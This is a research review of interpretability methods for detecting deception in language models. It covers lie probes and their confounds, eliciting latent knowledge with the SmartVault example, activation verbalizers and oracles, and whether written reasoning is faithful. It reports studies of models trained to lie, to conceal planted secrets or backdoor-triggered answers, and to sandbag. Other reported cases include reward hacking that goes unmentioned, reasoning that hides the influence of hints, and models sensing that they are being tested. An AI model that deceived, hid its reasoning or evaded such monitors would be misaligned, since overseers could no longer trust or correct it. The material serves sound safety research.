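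A lie probe can be highly selective without detecting lies. For example, a probe that detects the words "deceptive person" in the prompt would be highly selective, because it has memorised nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property, which is too strong an inference for lie probes.

### The instruction and the lie

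Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception, the layer for 2.7% and the facts for 2.5%. They conclude that these probes capture deceptive intent, which may be right, but the design cannot distinguish intending to deceive from having just processed an instruction to deceive.

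Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested this more directly by inserting answers that state no value, and so contain nothing to lie about. Probes could still distinguish honest from deceptive instructions, so a high score on that task is not enough to show that a probe detects lies. Jayabahu also tested whether such probes could rank a model's actual false answers above its true ones under the same deceptive instruction. The two tests with enough data gave AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080.

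### Lies of another kind

If a probe detects something common to all lies, it should work on kinds of lie absent from its training data. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive answers. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the models' internal states do contain the information needed to detect deception in those datasets. The standard instruction-pair probe averaged only 0.689, and it scored 0.374 on a dataset in which models contradict known facts under pressure. Choosing the best instruction pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, an upper limit that a user could not count on reaching.

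Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 open models that were prompted to lie, and all of the detectors improved as models became more capable. For one of them, a new "follow-up" probe, Cooney asked the model "Did you lie?" after its answer and trained the probe on activations at the model's yes or no. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models that had been trained to tell specific lies, after checking in their written reasoning that they believed otherwise. Every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models, though the follow-up probe kept the most signal. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that detectors that read more layers did not always do better on unfamiliar kinds of lie. One would expect this if the extra layers also supply more features specific to the training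 lies.

Even a probe that caught every lie would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead people with statements that aren't false, and that truth probes tend to miss this.

### Role-play and obedience

Suppose a user tells a model to play a flat-earther and then asks whether the Earth is a globe. The model answers that it is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the view that the model consistently states as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. By their definition, the flat-earther's answer is a lie even though it suits the character. This definition gives every answer a label, though one can object that actors don't lie when they play a part.

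They collected 8,916 answers from three models, some from the ordinary assistant and some from 15 such characters. Most existing probes separated the two groups fairly well. But the prompt gave the game away, because every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character. So the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt. They also built a test of obedience. The model must answer "What is 7+6?" with a number in square brackets, and the experimenters supply either "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, or "[11]", which is wrong but obedient. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a higher figure means that the probe ranks true answers as more honest:

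| How the researchers trained the probe | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" self-description | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| Facts, plus orders to give the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

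In the obedience column, three of the four older probes shown here give a higher score to the wrong answer in the right brackets, as do all the other older probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested. This is probably because honest answers in ordinary training data also tend to comply with instructions. The self-description probe is the exception, but it scored 0.000 on another test, in which the character privately holds a false belief. Reversing its sign would fix that score but make it fail the obedience test.

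The bottom row is the probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed. Its training data include questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, so the true answer differs from the obedient one. A perfect score on the obedience test is therefore expected. The result under the characters' prompts is better evidence, because the training data contain no characters. Still, a probe can pass every known test and have a confound that none of them covers. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe scored almost perfectly on obedience and on two further confounds, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt, so something other than those three confounds was misleading it.

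### Belief versus output

Suppose a model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia and conceals this. If the options are Canberra and Sydney, it has to say "Sydney". A probe that has learned to find the model's answer and pick the other option will name the right city every time, without reading anything about what the model knows. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a two-option probe with this weakness, which scored 0.985 when trained and tested under concealment.

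Dingeto fitted the probe on trials where the model answered honestly and tested it on trials where the model concealed the known answer. On honest trials, the known answer and the output are the same option, so a probe can succeed by detecting either. On concealing trials they differ, so the probe must detect the known answer to succeed. The probe that had scored 0.985 fell to chance, which shows that its high score did not come from a transferable signal for the known answer. A probe that perfectly tracked the output would have scored below chance, because it would have picked the model's false answer every time, so the result does not establish exactly what the probe had detected.

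The other change is to use more than two options. With $k$ options, a probe that knows only the output can rule out one of them on a concealing trial and must guess among the rest. If the wrong answer gives no hint about the right one, its best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{k-1}$$

which is 1 for two options and 0.33 for four. Idealised probes would score as follows on concealing trials:

| What the probe reads | 2 options, fitted on concealing trials | 2 options, fitted on honest trials | 4 options, fitted on concealing trials | 4 options, fitted on honest trials |
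|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the output | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| The known answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nothing useful | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The honest-trial test is still ambiguous when a question has only two options, because a score of 0 can be reversed and is therefore as informative about the right answer as a score of 1. With four options, knowing that the model said "Sydney" leaves Canberra, Melbourne and Perth all possible, so a high score requires some additional source of information.

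Dingeto's own probe passes the test. For each question he takes the activation at the last token of every option and averages the difference between the right option and the wrong ones:

$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(x_{q,\text{right}} - \frac{1}{k_q-1}\sum_{j \neq \text{right}} x_{q,j}\right)$$

Here $K$ is a set of questions that the model answers correctly when honest, and $k_q$ is the number of options for question $q$. For a new question, the probe picks the option whose activation points furthest along $w$. When eight models were instructed to deceive, the probe picked the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 25%. On questions that the models could not answer, it picked the correct answer only 28% to 40% of the time. If the probe had learned the facts itself or exploited the wording of the options, it should have done well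 on those questions too.

Jayabahu shows what happens when nobody separates belief from output. In his game, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an "ally" and report the opposite to a "rival". He trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived the rival every time. He then fitted a truth probe on the ally trials alone, where the true bit $t$ and the answer that the game calls for, $a$, are always equal. A truth probe and an answer probe fitted on these trials are the same probe. On rival trials $a = 1 - t$, so for any fixed set of scores

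$$\text{AUROC}_a = 1 - \text{AUROC}_t$$

At the last layer, this probe scored 0.006 as a detector of the truth on rival trials, but 0.994 as a detector of the required answer. A new probe fitted on both ally and rival trials recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from itself or had stopped representing it. The new probe had about twice as much training data and needed labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model in use may not have. The prompt also states the bit, so the new probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit from two quantities and a rule, a probe could read it only in much deeper layers. This counts against simple copying, but the models deceived less reliably in that variant.

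### One direction for every condition

Researchers often fit a new probe for each prompt or model and compare the scores. When Jayabahu did this for 14 wordings of an instruction to deceive, all given to Llama 3.1 8B, most of the apparent change in the model's representation of truth came from differences between the probes. The AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had inverted that representation. He then applied a single direction, fitted under a fifteenth wording, to all 14, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For the wording that had produced 0.080, this fixed direction scored 0.986 on the same trials, although both probes were perfect on held-out honest trials.

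A frozen direction can also be misleading. When Jayabahu applied a direction fitted on the game with a stated bit to the variant with an inferred bit, its score fell to 0.282 in one model, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. Reporting both scores is sensible because a gap between them shows that either the activations or the fitted direction has moved.

### Labels that depend on what the model believes

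Hollinsworth and colleagues try to label belief itself. They count a model as believing a statement if the context clearly supports it, if the model asserts it once they remove some pressure to say otherwise, or if training has instilled it. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, nearly all labelled from the context or from well-known facts. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that can be labelled only with further knowledge of the model. Their most complex probe is a small transformer that takes in activations from six layers and many tokens.

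In one test, the researchers put multiple-choice questions to a model and kept those it answered the same way ten times out of ten. They treated that answer as the model's belief. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and sampled until they had one reply that followed the hint and one that did not, neither of which mentioned it. Next, they asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint, inserted "Yes" or "No" as the reply, and compared the probe's scores for each. For Qwen3.5 models with at least nine billion parameters, the complex probe separated the two kinds of reply almost perfectly. Ten identical answers are good evidence of a belief, but the reply that contradicts the belief also agrees with the hint, so the probe may have succeeded partly by detecting agreement with the hint.

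The other test uses 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the Chinese government's position. Another model rated the answers, and the researchers kept only those rated clearly false or clearly truthful. In every model except the smallest, every type of probe they tested, including the linear ones, reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. Because the labels come from the judge model's ratings, we can only infer that the tested models believe their false answers to be false. This is plausible because the same models sometimes answer these questions truthfully. The probes might also be detecting a recognisable style in official positions, though that would not easily explain why probes trained on quite different falsehoods transfer so well.

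### Who reads the state

If a probe passed all of these tests, it would show that the model's activations carry the information that a statement conflicts with what the model believes. That may be enough for monitoring. But a researcher can read this information from the activations even if the model does not. The probe is therefore evidence that the model has first-order knowledge, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but not that the model has access to the fact that it knows this.

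One reply is that a liar, unlike someone who is mistaken, knows that her statement is false and has to keep what she believes apart from what she says. If a probe responds to lies and not to mistakes, the state it detects would seem to be about a belief, and so to be a meta-representation.

The argument overstates what lying requires. On Fallis's account, a liar must believe that her statement is false, but she need not also have the thought that she believes this. Jayabahu's game shows the difference, because a model can play it perfectly by computing the bit, checking who is asking and flipping the bit for a rival. The model has to represent the bit and the listener, but not its own beliefs. More elaborate deception, such as keeping a false story consistent over many conversations, might well be easier for a model that represents what it knows and what it has told people. That is a reason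 to look for such a representation, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

The way researchers train these probes also supports a first-order reading. Experimenters or other models wrote most of the "lies" in the training data and inserted them as the model's replies, so the model being probed never decided to say them. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes, trained on this kind of data, also detect false answers that a model produces itself. The most likely common element is a conflict between the statement and what the model takes to be true, which is present whoever wrote the statement.

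The follow-up question seems to get closer to self-knowledge, since it makes the model assess its own answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used the model as its own detector, measuring how strongly it leaned towards saying that its answer had depended on the hint. In the larger Qwen models, this worked about as well as their best probe. Here the model's own output does depend on the relevant information. But the model could produce that output by rereading the conversation, working out the right answer again and noticing that its earlier answer was different, much as it would check someone else's answer.

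Steering experiments can test whether a direction affects the model's output, which probes alone cannot show. Dingeto added his direction to the activations at a wrong option, and Gemma 2 9B then chose that option 18.9% of the time, against 0.5% for random directions of matching size. Adding the direction that favours the option's letter as an output had no effect, so Dingeto's direction does not change the model's choice merely by making a letter more likely. Removing his direction did not show that it is necessary, and the model may hold the same information in other forms. A direction that reveals information accurately may also have little effect when used for steering. In Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma, adding the direction that recovered the true bit perfectly made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful at the strengths he tried.

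Even a strong steering effect would not show whether the model knows about its internal state. Warming the metal strip in a thermostat switches the heating off, which proves only that the thermostat uses the strip. Similarly, if steering makes the model represent "Sydney" as correct and it then answers "Sydney", this proves only that the model uses that representation to produce its answer.

To support the stronger claim, a probe would first have to activate when the model asserts something it believes is false, even if the statement happens to be true. It would also have to stay inactive when a user makes the same statement, when the model quotes it, and when the model is honestly mistaken. That would tie the signal to the model's own assertions, but a model that represents only "this statement is false, and it is in my reply" could produce the same pattern. It is harder to tell whether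 the model represents "I believe that Sydney is not the capital" or just "Sydney is not the capital". Ordinary questions about the model's beliefs will rarely distinguish the two, because the model can answer them by considering what the capital of Australia is.

An intervention might show whether a supposed second-order state represents the model's own belief. After the model has answered "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, the experimenter could change that state and ask both "Is Sydney the capital?" and "Did you say what you believe?" If only the second answer changes, and does so in the same way across many topics and wordings, the state is a candidate for a representation of the model's own belief. If both answers change together, the experimenter has probably just changed which city the model thinks is the capital.

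## Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers can test a probe on questions they can already answer, such as what the capital of Australia is, but people would mostly want to use it on questions whose answers they cannot check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to tell people what it knows in that situation, and explained why the obvious method may fail.

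### The vault and the two reporters

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The building has too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI searches through action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

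A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake will get the same rating as a plan that stops the thief, because the footage will look just as good. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to work out somewhere in its computation that the swap will happen. This is what Christiano and colleagues mean when they say the predictor "knows" about the swap.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on scenarios simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would then hope that the reporter stays honest when the tampering is too subtle for anyone to see.

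This training could produce a direct translator, which converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is. The training could also produce a human simulator, which uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

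| What happens | Used in training? | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails and the diamond stays | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Yes | No | No | No |
| The thief takes it and clumsily tapes a photo of it over the lens | Yes | No | No | No |
| The thief leaves a fake and the labeller misses it | Only by mistake | Yes | No | Yes |
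| The AI's own plan replaces the diamond in a way nobody can follow | No | Yes, if asked | No | Yes |

Training compares a reporter $R$ only with the human's answers. Over $N$ scenarios $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, it minimises

$$L(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(R(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. In the top three rows the two reporters give identical answers, so they have identical losses, and nothing in the data favours either. If the labeller misses even one fake, the human simulator has the lower loss.

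Better labels rule out only some of the reporters that imitate a human observer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tampers with it on purpose and labels the result herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws and she exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 will miss what she did, so a reporter that imitates this observer will now make errors in training. A reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, will not make these errors, but it will fail later if the AI finds an attack based on physics that no human understands.

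Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into theorems. They call an answer $y$ to a question about some variable $Y$ honest if the system itself considers it the most probable value:

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

Here $\Pr_A$ is probability according to the system's own model of the world, and $o$ is what it observes. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will learn to simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, training can still produce a system that simulates the evaluator.

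The latter result applies to training that does not favour one equally capable system over another. It does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals and favour one kind of computation over another, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools in this way. Most of the work described below tries to read the model's knowledge from its activations instead of relying on its answers.

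If such a method produced a perfect direct translator, the translator would tell us that the diamond is gone, but it need not represent that it knows this. Friedl and colleagues' definition compares the answer with the system's model of the world, which need not include the system's own beliefs. Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit their questions to plain facts about the outside world and leave out whether the AI is "lying". The translator would therefore be like Stich's toddlers, who can say what they believe before they can say that they believe it. This ability would be enough to protect the diamond, but it is not second-order access.

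### A search for truth without labels

If human labels are the problem, one might try to do without them. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which they called contrast-consistent search. They turned each question into a pair of statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no", and recorded the activations for both. They then trained a probe $p$ to minimise

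$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Neither term uses the correct answer. Burns and colleagues hoped that truth would be one of the few properties in the activations to show this consistency.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many other properties have it too. If $f$ is any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, then setting $p(x^+) = f$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - f$ makes both terms exactly zero, so the method does not favor truth over $f$. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, and the probe tended to detect which word they had added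 instead of the reviewer's opinion.

The method is now mostly of historical interest, but the objection to it still matters. A typical person's beliefs are also consistent under negation, so a probe could satisfy the formula perfectly by tracking those beliefs, which would make it a human simulator.

### Models with planted answers

Researchers can also build a model whose knowledge they are sure of and test whether a method recovers it. Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes on prompts where the models were truthful and applied them to the prompts with "Bob". The best probe closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. It closed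 75% when the questions were also harder than those the probe was trained on. This harder test is closer to the vault example, where people can label only the easy cases.

Dingeto tested whether his recognition probe, described in the previous section, could distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that has lost it. He trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly unless a trigger was present. The probe still picked the hidden answer 85% of the time, compared with about 30% for questions the model could not answer. It did so 63% of the time for a version trained to imitate a weaker model. When training instead aimed to erase knowledge of a subject, the probe's accuracy on that subject fell to about the level for questions the model could not answer. The probe can therefore help make this distinction, though Dingeto warns that a model can be trained to evade it.

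Cywiński and colleagues, whose gender-denying models came up earlier, planted secrets of two other kinds. They trained each of 20 "Taboo" models to give hints about one word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. They trained another model to follow instructions written in base64, a standard way to encode text as letters and digits, without revealing them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cywiński and colleagues' best methods for reading the models' internal states recovered the Taboo word 4% of the time and the encoded instruction 52% of the time. One of Cywiński and colleagues' more successful methods used no activations and instead had the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is..."

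Planting an answer solves the labelling problem, because the researchers do not have to trust what the model writes. It also shows that a wrong or evasive answer is not due to mere ignorance. In the Taboo and gender experiments, it controls for the input too, since the prompts do not contain the secret. This control is weaker for the encoded instructions, because anyone who recognises base64 can decode them, although Karvonen and colleagues write that nobody could recover any of these secrets from the prompt alone.

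Other limitations are harder to fix. Narrow training may leave a trace in the activations that is easier to read than ordinary knowledge. To reduce this risk, 90% of the training data for the Taboo and gender models was general conversation. Researchers also know every answer they plant, so Mallen and Belrose's test cannot detect a human simulator. A reporter that worked out what a well-informed person would say would pass the test perfectly. None of the designs, including the gender experiment, checks whether the model represents the fact that it is concealing something.

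### Putting activations into words

A probe gives a number, and the logit lens gives a list of tokens. A verbalizer is a language model that takes in activations and describes them in sentences, often in reply to a question. This is much more convenient, but a fluent answer might not come from the activations.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether a verbalizer merely recovers the input text. In a common benchmark, the verbalizer reads activations for something like "United States" and must name the currency. They gave the same question and the original text, but no activations, to an ordinary copy of the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, this copy and a trained verbalizer both averaged 0.64. For Ministral 8B, the copy averaged 0.68 and the trained verbalizer 0.61. They also trained a separate model to rebuild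 the text from the activations. Answers based on the rebuilt text were about as good as the trained verbalizer's on most of the tasks.

The verbalizer may instead be answering from its own knowledge. Researchers trained a target model on biographies of invented people and gave a verbalizer its activations. When a person's name was a clue to nationality, a trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the facts were shuffled among the names, and to 0% when the countries were invented too. The researchers then taught the invented facts to the verbalizer and gave it activations from a model that had never seen them. The trained verbalizer gave the answers it had been taught 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, although those facts could not have been in the activations. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses explain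 some of this, but probably not the higher figures.

#### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues used a broader training set and adopted controls of this kind. Their activation oracle begins as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and in an early layer the researchers add a saved activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at each placeholder:

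$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The scaling gives every inserted activation the same size relative to $h_i$. The oracle learned from about a million training examples to answer questions about hidden instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after those whose activations it was given.

They then left the oracle unchanged and taught a copy of the target shuffled facts about 100 invented people. They ran that copy on "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food or sport. The facts were in neither the prompt nor the oracle's weights. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained oracle to about 14% with full training. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. These scores are low, but neither of the shortcuts above easily explains the improvement.

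The oracle found the Taboo models' secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read internal states. It scored 59% on the encoded instructions, compared with 52%. It often gives wrong answers without expressing doubt because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

#### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's training requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. Their system has a verbalizer, which turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation $z$, and a reconstructor, which tries to recover the activation from the explanation alone. Training minimises

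$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. Since only the text passes between them, the explanation has to carry information about the activation. The finished systems, for three Claude models, recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

This objective doesn't require the text to mean what it seems to mean. The verbalizer and reconstructor could have developed a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. The verbalizer could also have copied the input into its explanations. Some explanations do quote the input, but they couldn't copy all of it because the training contexts were longer than the explanations' length limit.

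A bigger problem is that the explanations invent things. They make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text never mentions. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. But the researchers could check only claims about the input, so they have no comparable error rate for claims about what the model was thinking.

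To test those claims, they edited explanations and watched how the model's behaviour changed. In one setting, the user asks Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt shows that even numbers earn a reward. The model nearly always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, reconstructed the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead. The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so this is good evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using.

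The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They read explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation mentioned a test. This flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work, and more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. The belief that it is being tested is still a first-order belief, because it is about the model's situation rather than its internal state.

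In their auditing experiment, it is harder to rule out the verbalizer's own knowledge as a source of its explanations. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fictional documents, including a made-up Oxford study, that described biases in the reward models used to train AI. It had then learned to exploit those biases. Auditing agents equipped with the autoencoder traced the behaviour to this knowledge without seeing the training data, and some explanations even named the study. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it had learned from the same documents and might have supplied the name itself after a much vaguer cue in the activation. Some cue seems necessary, because explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. Starting the verbalizer from a copy that had not been trained on the documents, as Karvonen and colleagues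 did for their oracles in the test with invented people, would separate these possibilities. The distinction may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the problem.

### Does a model explain itself best?

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. In the main test, the explainer receives a direction from the residual stream of the target, the model being explained, and must describe what kind of input activates that direction. The explainer sees no input text that it could copy. To check for memorisation, the paper includes a baseline that finds the most similar direction in the training set and repeats its description.

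The target in this table is Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of scores shows how another model rated descriptions of directions held out of training. Each direction ideally stands for one concept. The second column measures how well descriptions of whole activations predict where the target shows the same pattern. The maximum is 100 in both columns.

| Explainer | Single directions | Whole activations |
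|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no prior alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Most similar training example | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target beats Qwen and a 70B Llama model almost nine times its size. But the table largely supports the earlier objection from Singh and colleagues that other models are at a disadvantage because they have to learn a translation. Two close relatives of the target match it on single directions, and one of them also matches it on whole activations. It is hard to see why a relative would share an advantage that came from a special ability to inspect oneself. The 70B model also improves greatly if the researchers first train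 a layer that maps the target's activations onto its own. A gap remains on whole activations even with this layer, but a single linear map may be an imperfect translation.

This objection does not apply to everything that Li, Guo and colleagues found. In another test, the explainer is given a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and must predict how the target's answer would change without the hint, so there is no activation to translate. After training, Qwen3 8B exactly predicted its own behaviour 83.4% of the time, while a trained Llama 3.1 8B exactly predicted Qwen's behaviour 58.1% of the time. The most likely explanation is self-simulation, in which Qwen can work out what it would answer without the hint and report that. As noted earlier, this involves nothing second-order.

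Models don't predict their own behaviour better than outsiders do in every test of this kind. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other's answers as well as the other predicted its own. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's ordinary explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behaviour more than outsiders' explanations did, even when the outsiders were stronger.

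The test with directions also does not measure privileged access as defined earlier, because Li, Guo and colleagues gave the outsiders the same internal vector that the target received. The result shows which model reads the vector best, but not whether someone who could only question the target would have learned less.

### Does training reveal access or create it?

Verbalizers describe activations that a researcher has copied from one run of a model and inserted into another. In normal operation, a model's later layers use what earlier layers computed, but a vector from the middle of the network is never returned to the input for the model to describe. Li, Guo and colleagues keep the target model fixed and train a separate explainer, and they acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. An accurate verbalizer built from a copy of the model shows that the activation carries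 the information and that the copy can learn to express it.

How much the training adds depends on the task. On whole activations, untrained Llama scored 43.3 with the best of five attempts, not far below the 49.7 it reached after training. On single directions, training nearly doubled its score. When Qwen had to predict the effect of replacing one of its own activations, training raised the share of exactly correct answers from 5.0% to 64.0%. An untrained model may do poorly because it misunderstands an unfamiliar kind of prompt, so poor results before training do not prove that it lacks the ability. Karvonen and colleagues suspect this happened with their own untrained models, which classified texts at close to chance.

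The speed of learning is some evidence that training reveals an existing ability. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores at explaining its own activations, while Qwen, explaining the same activations, reached 24% to 66% of its lower final scores. Llama apparently had less to learn, but this would also be expected if Llama needed to learn only how to answer, while Qwen had to learn an unfamiliar format as well. A linear probe can also learn from a few hundred examples, and this isn't taken as evidence that the model could already read the probe's answer.

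Singh and colleagues caution that fine-tuning, including training models to report injections, shows which abilities researchers can induce, since it may install a mechanism made for the task. To show that training had revealed something already there, researchers could train a model to report one kind of state and test it on a very different kind, with no copied activations in the prompt. The model probably had the information available for report all along if it needed only a few examples of how to phrase the answer for the new kind. If it needed thousands of fresh examples for each kind, training was more likely building a new detector each time.

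## Whether written reasoning reports its causes

Verbalizers need access to a model's activations, but most people who want to know why a model gave an answer can only read the reasoning it wrote before answering. That reasoning is faithful to the degree that it states what caused the answer. To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know the cause in advance, so they usually introduce one themselves.

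### The same question with and without a hint

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview which culture people once called the temple-mound builders. The model correctly chose (A) Mississippian. When the prompt also said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (B) Hohokam, the model switched to B. In one response it wrote that it should respect the professor's choice. In another it asserted that the Hohokam were the mound builders and never mentioned the professor.

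If $M(q)$ is the model's answer to question $q$, and $h_b$ is a hint that points to answer $b$, the hint counts as having influenced the model when

$$M(q) \neq b \quad \text{and} \quad M(q + h_b) = b$$

Researchers then check the reasoning only in these cases, usually with a second language model as judge. Chua and Evans told their judge that the reasoning had to describe the hint's effect, so repeating the professor's opinion was not enough.

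Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so a changed answer doesn't quite prove that a cue influenced the model. Chua and Evans measured this noise by adding the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:", which changed 1% to 4% of answers. The professor's opinion changed 18.7% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and the neutral phrase changed 1.3%, so noise accounts for at most about 7% of the switches after the professor's opinion. But when they planted an answer in an earlier turn of the conversation, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking switched only 2.2% of the time, compared with 1.4% after the neutral phrase. Gemini never acknowledged the planted answer's effect, but that means little if most of the switches were noise.

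*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced a way to test whether a model's written reasoning reports what changed its answer. Suggested answers and biased examples changed the models' choices, but their written reasoning gave other reasons. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint and questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

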